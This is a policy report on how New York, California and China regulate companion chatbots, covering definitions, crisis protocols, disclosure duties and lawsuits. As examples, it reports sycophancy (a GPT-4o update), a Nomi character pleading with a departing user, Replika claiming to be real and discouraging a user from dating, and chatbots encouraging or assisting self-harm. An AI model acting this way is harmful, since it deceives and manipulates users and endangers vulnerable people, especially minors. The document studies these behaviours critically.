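# Rules for humanlike companion AI in China, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere

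## What companion AI is and which of its behaviors a law can reach

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. Its replies come from a large language model, the same kind of software that general assistants such as ChatGPT use. The company offering the chatbot adds a name, a personality, often a face and a voice, and a record of what the user has said before. American statutes usually call this company the operator, and Chinese law calls it the provider. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. China issued binding national measures in April 2026, and more American states passed laws that year. The European Union has no separate companion law, but its AI Act includes a general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

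Replika, one of the best-known products, gives each user a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. Nomi relies more on text. The user writes a description of the companion's character, and subscribers can create several companions. Linky is closer to a marketplace, with daily tasks, slot-machine games and a large catalogue of characters. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined these three apps and two others, Paradot and HiWaifu, in November 2025, following a fixed script first as a new user and then as a paying one. They cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

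General assistants can fill the same role without being designed for it. They answer at any hour in a friendly tone, and many remember earlier conversations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. The paper notes that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface, some of the users who complained were mourning the old model.

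Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend on what the survey asks. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the shares were 7% and 20%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*, based on a survey from autumn 2025, reports that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. But in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that works on children's media, 72% of teenagers had used AI companions at least once and 52% used them at least a few times a month.

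Those two sets of numbers differ partly because the surveys measured different things. Common Sense Media included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions, left out homework helpers, and counted anyone who had tried a companion even once. Pew asked about particular purposes. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a more recent and wider Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, a figure between the other two.

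### Seven design behaviors

A design behavior is something the product does because of how its maker built it, not because a user forced it to. Seven design behaviors matter for the laws.

1. Claiming to be human or to have feelings. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away.
2. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy when it extends to agreeing with whatever the user believes. OpenAI withdrew one update of GPT-4o after finding that it validated users' doubts and fueled their anger.
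3. Romantic or sexual role-play. The Grok app from Elon Musk's company xAI offered a character for sexually explicit role-play while, reportedly, its App Store rating admitted 12-year-olds.
4. Discouraging the user from leaving. When a tester told Nomi that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, the reply included "Wait, please don't go!"
5. Prompting the user to return. Replika, Linky and Paradot pay a small sum of in-app currency for the first visit of each day, and Linky sends dozens of notifications daily.
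6. Reusing personal disclosures from memory. Paradot tells users that it is forming memories of them and, when they tap to read these, shows an offer to upgrade.
7. Responding to a user in crisis. A chatbot may answer a mention of suicide with a hotline number, or it may make things worse: *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites earlier research in which companions encouraged self-harm.

In practice, these behaviors occur together. One Replika user, whose post Knox and colleagues reproduce, reported that the chatbot had repeatedly said it preferred that the user date nobody else, which involves romantic role-play, a claim to feelings and a pull away from other people at once. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, attributes these products' hold on users to the combination of instant replies, retained context and adjustable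 personas. Some posters described a companion drifting into a romantic or sexual role they did not want.

Whether a law reaches a behavior also depends on where in the product the behavior occurs. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of humanlike design, including 84 in text or images from the model, 67 in the app's interface, and 20 that they could not assign to either. Daily rewards and push notifications are ordinary app code, so a statute that regulates only what the chatbot writes in conversation would not cover most of the fifth behavior, however strictly a court read it.

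### The legal tools

Lawmakers have used a fairly small set of tools. In *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank on data policy, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Nearly all of them contained a disclosure duty, which requires the operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The bills differ mainly in timing. Some require a notice at the start or every three hours, while others, including one in South Carolina, require reminders every hour or half hour.

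Disclosure addresses the claim to be human but little else on the list. One of the case studies in Knox and colleagues opens with a Replika user's post that begins "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine" and then worries about what will become of the companion when nobody is there to talk to it. That is one person's account, but it shows that users can know a companion is an AI and still be attached to it.

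A ban on a behavior goes further. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) separates two kinds of such bans. One covers chatbots that mimic people in ways that foster attachment, for example by keeping secrets with the user or simulating loneliness. The other covers techniques for holding attention, such as urging the user to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions. Flattery is harder to ban because telling users they are right is sycophantic only if they are wrong. Before California and New York adopted their second laws in autumn 2026, the tracker marked only one enacted statute, Washington's HB 2225, as addressing sycophancy.

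A crisis protocol sets out what the chatbot and its operator must do when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. It usually requires them to detect such messages and refer the user to a hotline. The Future of Privacy Forum called most of these safeguards reactive, because they take effect only after the user has voiced distress. None of the bills it reviewed capped session length or required the software to end a risky conversation automatically.

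Age assurance is any method of establishing whether a user is a minor, from a signal sent by the device to an identity check. It determines which users are protected by the rules on companion behavior, but does not itself restrict that behavior. Under several bills, a user's own word or a typed-in birth date does not count as proof of age (Gluck and Fryc, *Common Chatbot Provisions*, 2026). This is reasonable, since the most popular chatbots officially bar children under 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). But operators that must verify age collect more data about everyone, including adults.

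Two other tools apply to the company. A duty to assess risk requires the operator to look for foreseeable harms, including harms to minors, and document what it finds. An audit requires an independent outsider to do this instead, which matters most when an honest assessment would count against a feature that earns money.

Regulating memory also requires rules on data use, because companies can reuse conversations in ways users don't see. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, read the privacy policies and terms of six romantic AI services, three Western and three Chinese, and found that only three offered any way to keep conversations out of model training. Nomi's terms allowed the company to use what users had written as part of a financing or sale of the service. Rules on what a chatbot may write to users don't cover these uses, so some American bills also limit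 collecting, sharing or selling chat logs, or training models on minors' data.

### Rules on outputs and rules on procedures

A law can regulate what a chatbot says or what procedures its operator must follow, and Nomi's plea to a departing user shows the difference. If a statute forbids chatbots to express distress when a minor wants to log off, a screenshot of the plea being made to a minor is evidence of a breach, and a parent can collect it. If a statute instead requires the operator to assess once a year whether its chatbot manipulates users who say goodbye, and to publish the result, the same screenshot does not by itself prove a breach. The regulator has to ask for the assessment and judge whether it was adequate. An operator with a thorough assessment may be in full compliance while its chatbot keeps pleading, and an operator that never wrote one is in breach even if its chatbot never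 pleads.

Output rules are concrete, and people outside the company can check compliance. The main difficulty is that a language model composes each reply afresh, so an operator can make a forbidden sentence rare but can hardly promise that it will never appear. Requiring perfect compliance therefore bans the product in effect, while requiring only reasonable measures makes the rule partly one about procedure. Output rules also encourage operators to replace banned tactics with permitted ones. For example, a chatbot that may not sound hurt can still mention, just as the user is leaving, that it had something interesting to share.

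Procedural rules handle substitution better, since a competent risk assessment would measure the effect on the user rather than check for listed phrases. They can also cover the interface, including notifications and rewards. Their weakness is that a company can complete the paperwork without changing the product, and users can rarely tell.

Some legal tools regulate both procedure and output. A crisis protocol, for example, is a procedure that must end in a hotline referral. A disclosure duty also regulates output, but unlike a ban, it requires a statement. That difference matters constitutionally in the United States, where the Future of Privacy Forum warned that recurring mandatory notices, and duties to report on what users say about suicide, could raise questions of compelled speech under the First Amendment.

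### Three ways of defining the regulated product

These duties apply only to products that fall within the law's definition. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) distinguishes eleven patterns of definition in the American bills, but for companions the choice is among three: a law can cover any software that simulates conversation, software that can do certain things, or software built or sold for a certain purpose.

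A homework assistant for 14-year-olds that runs on a general language model might explain algebra, remember which topics the pupil found hard, and start each session by asking how the last test went.

A law that covers any simulated conversation, as a Vermont bill (H 783) proposed, would apply to a homework assistant and to the scripted help window on a shop's website. Maine's LD 2162 limited the definition to systems that use AI, which excludes some scripted tools but still covers the homework assistant. Such broad definitions avoid arguments about borderline cases, but they subject many products with none of the seven behaviors to the same duties as Replika.

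A definition based on what the product can do may or may not cover the homework assistant. California's SB 243 uses this kind of definition. According to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, it covers chatbots that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social or emotional needs over repeated interactions. The homework assistant has the memory, and its model could probably console a pupil who brought up a quarrel with a friend. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that capability tests may catch tutoring tools for this reason. California excludes chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but it is debatable whether algebra practice counts as productivity, and whether the chatbot is still used "solely" for that once the pupil has started to confide in it.

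New York's 2025 law defines companion AI by what the product does in use, an approach that Gluck and Fryc list as a separate model. It covers a chatbot only if it retains information from earlier sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. For a tutoring chatbot, "Were you nervous?" is probably an emotional question, while "How did the test go?" probably is not. An operator who wanted to stay outside the law could delete the first question and have the chatbot steer personal talk back to algebra, which would also remove some of the behavior that worries lawmakers.

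A law that defines companion AI by its purpose excludes homework assistants. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, defines a companion by whether its developer designed or marketed it to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. That definition doesn't cover an algebra tutor unless it is marketed as a friend, but it may well not cover a general assistant either. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of American children aged 9 to 17, found that 85% of those who use AI had used it for schoolwork and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. More of them named ChatGPT as the AI they used most than named any other product. Many of these children probably use the same software for homework and for emotional support, and a law that considers only what the software was made for will not account for the second use.

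## The first US laws: New York and California in 2025

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. In October of that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters created mostly by other users. She alleged that his long and intimate conversations with its chatbots had led to his death. The suit also named Google and Character.AI's two founders, whom Google had hired back weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the federal court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the terms (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the maker of a chatbot is liable for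 a user's suicide.

Other families had sued in the meantime, and Character.AI changed its product before any court ordered it to. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including Stories, which depicted explicit and romantic scenarios.

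Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property. Character.AI is trying to sell or license substantially all its assets, free of existing claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. The auction is scheduled for 1 December and the court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy petition normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, so families with open claims may have to share the sale proceeds with its other creditors.

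The second death involved a general assistant. Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, used ChatGPT for homework and later, his parents say, as a substitute for human company. He died by suicide in 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had helped him explore methods. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) repeats their claim that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach".

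That suit is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with a dozen others so that they share evidence and rulings on common legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court was still choosing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 14 October four more people filed similar suits, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also cite the flattery and imitated emotion of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

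Only Setzer's death could have prompted the first bills. New York enacted its law in May 2025, three months before Raine's parents sued, and California's bill was already well advanced when they did. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, referred to Setzer in a statement for a committee hearing in July.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to supply information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, test for harm to children and teenagers, enforce age limits and handle the contents of conversations. The orders did not limit what the chatbots could say or do. The commission issued them under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

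### New York's 2025 law

New York's legislature passed its short AI companion law as Part U of a budget bill. The law became Article 47 of the state's General Business Law and has been in force since 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text.

The definition covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human or humanlike relationship, which can be platonic or romantic. The system must also remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a continuing dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts customer service systems, a business's internal tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that the last exemption covers ChatGPT, and if a court agreed, the law would not protect a New York teenager who used ChatGPT as Raine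 did.

An operator has two duties. The first is to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken or written, and it must go to every user, adult or child, even those who already know they are talking to an AI. The law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to end an interaction. On the natural reading, someone who opens the app ten times a day for twenty minutes each time needs to be shown only one notice that day.

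Second, nobody may offer an AI companion in New York without a crisis protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At a minimum, the system must recognize such messages and refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. Self-harm includes deliberate injury without intent to die, so the duty covers a teenager who mentions cutting. The law does not specify what the chatbot may write after it has shown the number, beyond what "addressing" the problem might imply. Operators do not have to publish the protocol or report how often it is used.

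Only the attorney general can sue under the article. A court can order the operator to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per day for a violation, and the money goes into a state fund for suicide prevention. If a court treated a missing notice as one continuing violation, an operator would owe at most about $5.5 million for a full year, regardless of how many users it had in the state. That could put a small app out of business, but it would be a minor expense for a company the size of OpenAI.

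### California's SB 243, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

**Definition.** A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. There are three exceptions:

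- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- characters in video games that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user.

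The word "only" makes California's first exception much narrower than New York's. According to his parents, Raine talked to ChatGPT about his anxiety as well as his homework, so California's law would probably cover his use, but New York's might not.

**Notice to adults.** The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person talking to it would be misled into thinking it human. The law sets no interval for repeating the notice.

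**Crisis protocol.** California bars a chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. Unlike New York's law, which starts from what the user writes, California's starts from what the chatbot writes. But the requirement is to maintain a protocol, so if a chatbot shows the hotline number and then discusses methods of suicide or self-harm, the operator can argue that it had a protocol that failed on this occasion. It is unclear whether a court would find a violation.

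Three more duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Finally, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. The last duty is narrow. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old in a romantic text role-play that it loves him and describes a kiss, it has produced no image and given no direct instruction. Intimate conversation of that kind was at the center of Garcia's suit. Adam's Law, which California adopted in 2026, replaces these rules for minors, and most of its duties begin in July 2027.

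**Warning.** Every operator must disclose, wherever users can reach the service, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from responding about suicide. They must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and leave anything that identifies a user out of the reports. The office posts data from the reports online.

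**Right to sue.** Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can bring a civil action. They can seek a court order against the operator, reasonable legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law names no public enforcer. Its remedies add to those under other laws, so a family can still bring an ordinary product liability claim.

The $1,000 minimum lets people sue over harm that is hard to value in money. The requirement to show injury will still exclude many people. A user who never received a notice has to show that its absence harmed them, which is difficult if they knew all along that they were talking to software. But a company with many injured users could owe far more than in New York. At $1,000 each, 5,500 people with one violation apiece would match a full year of New York's maximum penalty.

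### Who gets a notice in California

A retired man in Fresno might talk to a Replika companion every evening. The app calls itself an AI companion and the character is plainly an animated figure, so a reasonable person would not take it for a human being. SB 243 therefore does not entitle him to a notice, whereas in New York he would see one every day.

Suppose that after a year he asks the character whether it is real, and it answers that it is as real as he is. He half believes it. The test is what a reasonable person would believe, so his own belief does not settle the matter. His lawyer would argue that the test should be applied to the conversation, in which the chatbot has just misled him. The company would point to the label on the app. It is unclear under SB 243 which of them is right, and a cautious operator would avoid the argument by displaying a label permanently on the screen.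 That would satisfy the law, but it would do little about his attachment or the chatbot's claim to be real.

The second condition, that the operator knows a user is a minor, is harder to apply. A 15-year-old in California might sign up with a false birth year that makes her 21, then spend several weeks telling the chatbot about ninth grade, a chemistry test and her mother taking her phone away. Any adult reading those messages would guess her age. But it's possible that no employee has read them, and SB 243 doesn't require the operator to check anyone's age.

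If knowledge means that a person at the company is aware of her age, the company does not know it. The case for knowledge is much stronger if the company runs software that estimates age from conversations and the software has marked her account as probably under 18. An operator that never estimates its users' ages is therefore in a safer legal position than one that does. Another California statute, due to apply from 2027, should close part of this gap, but only if the phone has her real age. It requires app developers to request an age signal from the device or app store. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that a developer who receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

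Until the operator knows the girl is a minor, SB 243 gives her the same protections as any adult, which are the crisis protocol and a general warning about minors. Once it knows, she also gets the AI disclosure, the measures on sexual content and the break reminders. She might still never see a reminder, because the first is due after three hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) cites an average of about two hours a day for users of Character.AI, which is too short to trigger a reminder even in a single sitting. Researchers have some evidence on whether such reminders help when they do appear.

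### What the legislature removed

Padilla's bill was much stronger in July 2025 than when the governor signed it. The table compares the enacted text with a summary of the July version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to stop the chatbot giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use | Nothing |
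| AI notice | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For adults, only where a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always |
| Sexual content | Nothing | Reasonable measures for known minors |
| Figures to report | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services |
| Audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |
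| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Also productivity tools, some game characters and some voice assistants |

The greatest loss is the protection from unpredictable rewards, in the first row. Such rewards keep people playing slot machines because the player never knows which pull will pay, so there is always a reason to try once more. Another committee analysis from the California Legislature used the psychologists' term for this, a variable reinforcement schedule. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that the bill as introduced protected only minors from such rewards and that later versions protected all users.

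This clause would have applied to several behaviors that researchers found in companion apps. Linky's slot-machine games give unpredictable rewards. Replika's daily reward is predictable, but it encourages more use, and so does a Nomi character that begs a departing user to stay. However, the clause referred to rewards from the chatbot, so an operator could have claimed that a game elsewhere in the app did not count. The phrase "encouraging increased engagement" was also extremely broad. A chatbot that remembers a user's sister and asks how she is doing encourages engagement, and so does nearly every improvement to the product. A trade coalition that included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill in July. The legislature deleted the whole clause, although it could have narrowed it to rewards and pleas to stay.

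The change to the reports matters because a count of how often the chatbot brought up suicide would have measured the product's behavior, while a count of referrals mostly reflects how many users the operator has and how good its detection is. An operator whose software misses most cries for help will report a low number, which readers could mistake for a good result. The bill as introduced went further and would have required operators to report how many minors attempted or died by suicide after the operator detected suicidal thoughts. Few operators could have known this, and the legislature dropped the requirement early on.

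The weaker bill passed easily, by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). New York had passed its law five months before SB 243 was signed, and SB 243 no longer contained anything about companies' techniques for increasing engagement. Still, in a California Senate press release about the signing, one supporter praised SB 243 as the country's first law to set guard rails and warned that those techniques were creating dependency and even addiction in children.

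### The veto of AB 1064

California's legislature also passed a much stricter bill that autumn, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging a child to harm themselves or others, or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. SB 243 requires procedures and reasonable measures, whereas AB 1064 would have required operators to keep a chatbot away from children if they could foresee any of the harmful conduct.

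Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" and said he supported its goal, but he feared that such broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely and to judge what it tells them, and that they can't if the law keeps them away from it.

His first argument is strong, because determined users can often talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, and hardly any operator could honestly say that harmful output was unforeseeable. Read strictly, AB 1064 might have kept children from using general assistants as well as romantic companions, if the assistants met its definition. The argument about education is a weaker defense of companions in particular, because a teenager can learn to check a chatbot's claims about history without having a simulated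 romantic partner. About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, under pressure from lawsuits, announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors, so at least one large operator was able to accept a restriction of this kind.

Two measures from 2026, Adam's Law and a New York law, list features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to minors. In January, Padilla had already proposed a smaller fix to SB 243. His bill, SB 300, would have required operators to prevent sexually explicit material for minors outright. The industry coalition objected that nobody had yet had a chance to see how SB 243, then less than two weeks old, worked in practice.

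### Enforcement so far

The large public lawsuits of 2026 do not enforce either law. Neither New York nor California is among the nine states that sued OpenAI, and the claims Bernard and Hendrix describe concern misleading statements about safety and the use of children's data. Raine's parents sued before SB 243 became law, and a court could rule for them on every point without interpreting it.

Who enforces each law also affects what outsiders can see. In New York, enforcement depends on the attorney general, who may persuade an operator to change its product without filing a case. In California, users can sue, but they first have to find out that something went wrong, and the audits that might have helped them do so were dropped.

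The crisis protocols are the easiest part to check because operators have had to publish details of them on their websites since 1 January 2026. But SB 243 sets no minimum for those details. One company can describe how it detects risk, what the chatbot does next and how often the system fails, while another posts a paragraph with a hotline number, and both can claim to have complied. The state will not collect figures until July 2027, when the first reports should cover the referrals operators made in 2026.

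## China's rules, from the December 2025 draft to the April 2026 measures

Less than three months after California's governor signed SB 243, China proposed rules much broader than that law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China or 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. On 10 April 2026 it issued the final version jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. These Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services have been in force since 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains all 32 articles.

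The Measures cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and regulations on protecting minors online. They are departmental rules, so they rank below those laws and regulations. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China's earlier rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI still apply, so a companion app has to comply with those rules as well as the Measures.

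The draft was accompanied by an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarizes the commentary. Li mentioned the lawsuits against Character.AI and the penalties that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on Replika. He worried about leaks of users' most intimate thoughts, dependence that leads people to withdraw from real life, and weak age checks and content filters, but noted that China's cabinet wants companion AI to develop faster. Article 6 of the final text likewise encourages companion services for children, older people and groups with special needs, while later articles restrict what those services may do.

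Chen Zihan offers a more theoretical justification in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), an essay in Legal Daily (法治日报). Chen argues that Chinese AI law first regulated data and algorithms, then content, and now relationships. A companion's messages may each be lawful but together manipulate the user, so a regulator who checks only individual messages will miss the harm.

### Which services the Measures cover

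Article 2 applies to AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. Such interaction includes emotional care, companionship and support in any medium. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

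That condition matters for a homework assistant that starts out exempt as an educational tool and remembers how a 14-year-old's last test went. If the pupil begins to confide in it every evening about quarrels, and it remembers them and asks about them, it may lose the exemption even though its maker has changed nothing. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼*, a commentary from Internet Law Review, calls this "functional drift" and doubts that a law can draw its line by type of service when a general assistant such as ChatGPT can also cause dependence. In 张's reading, the test is whether the core service is meant to build and maintain an emotional relationship, which would leave out most general assistants. The exemption is narrower, because it depends on what a service involves and does not mention its purpose.

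Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, says long-term memory and an assigned persona are the features most likely to bring a product within the rules. He was commenting in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) on the decision to switch off custom characters on Doubao and Qwen, two large chatbot services, on the day the Measures took effect.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures cover foreign companies. Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely because the text does not mention foreign providers, whereas China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly apply to them. Commenting on the draft in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that its wording limits its scope by where the users are, not where the provider is.

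The final version keeps that wording. It covers services offered to 境内公众, "the public within the territory", the same phrase used in Article 2 of the generative AI rules, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The 2026 Measures therefore probably cover a Californian company offering a companion to people in Shanghai. It is less clear how they would be enforced against that company, because they lack the 2023 rules' separate article on acting against noncompliant services from abroad. They also require providers to send safety reports to the regulator in their own province, but a company without a Chinese office has no such regulator. The Measures do not cover a Chinese company whose companion is available only to users overseas.

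### Flattery, dependence and manipulation

Article 8 lists seven kinds of forbidden activity. Several repeat existing Chinese rules for online services, such as bans on endangering national security, spreading pornography or extracting state secrets. A companion also may not encourage, glorify or hint at suicide or self-harm, or verbally abuse users. It may not generate content for minors that could lead them to copy dangerous behavior or pick up bad habits.

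Two clauses bear directly on how companions work. One bars providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The other bars emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. An obvious example would be a character that says it will feel abandoned unless the user buys it a present.

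It is unclear how much a regulator has to prove under the clause on catering. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis on an American law and policy site, treats dependence and damage to relationships as alternatives, so either would be enough. The Japanese translation requires both. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, a report from China's Economic Information Daily, gives the Chinese wording. It joins catering and inducing dependence with a list comma (、), then sets off the damage to relationships with an ordinary comma. This suggests that the offense requires such damage, but it doesn't settle the matter.

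The difference is large in practice. Suppose a companion praises a man's bad poems every night and he comes to depend on it. The provider may be in breach if dependence is enough. But if the rule also requires damage to relationships, the provider is not in breach until the man starts to neglect his wife or friends, and a regulator would need evidence about his private life to prove this.

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Companies are more likely to set targets for daily users or conversation length than to state any of these goals explicitly, and the Measures do not say when such a target becomes a goal of inducing addiction. The article also requires providers to be able to warn about excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. Regulators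 can check these capabilities more easily than they can prove what a provider intended.

### Notices, reminders and leaving the app

Under Article 18, providers must tell every user that they are interacting with an AI service, not a person. When a provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction in a user, it must repeat the notice conspicuously, for instance in a pop-up.

The same article requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, but English-language accounts disagree about when this rule applies. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties that arise when a user shows signs of dependence, while Just Security applies it to users of any age. The Chinese text supports Just Security. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article from the overseas edition of People's Daily, the engineer Zheng Qinghua explains that providers must remind users to watch the time each time their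 continuous use passes another two hours (每超过2小时). The sentence does not mention dependence, and the draft gave the reminder its own article, so the rule applies to everyone. But the Measures do not define "continuous", so someone who talks to their companion for ninety minutes before work and ninety minutes in bed may never see a reminder.

Chinese commentators disagree about what such notices achieve. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a longer analysis from Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect emotional dependence to become much less likely once users clearly know that they are talking to a machine. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, suggests in the People's Daily article that as the conversations continue, a child may care less about whether the other party is a machine and more about getting a response. The case of the Replika user who worried about the companion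 despite knowing that it was a program suggests that adults can react the same way.

Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way out and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword. They may not hold the user by carrying on the conversation. Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!" would break this rule if the user had typed an exit command, whatever the user's age. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the user has only mentioned being tired. It does not cover a notification sent an hour later to lure the user back, since by then the user has left. To act against such a notification, a regulator would have to rely on the vaguer Articles 8 and 10.

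When the company wants to end the relationship, Article 20 requires it to warn users in advance, or to publish a notice promptly if it could not do so.

### Emergencies

Under Article 12, providers must require all users, including adults, to register and to give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The contact details are for the crisis protocol in Article 13.

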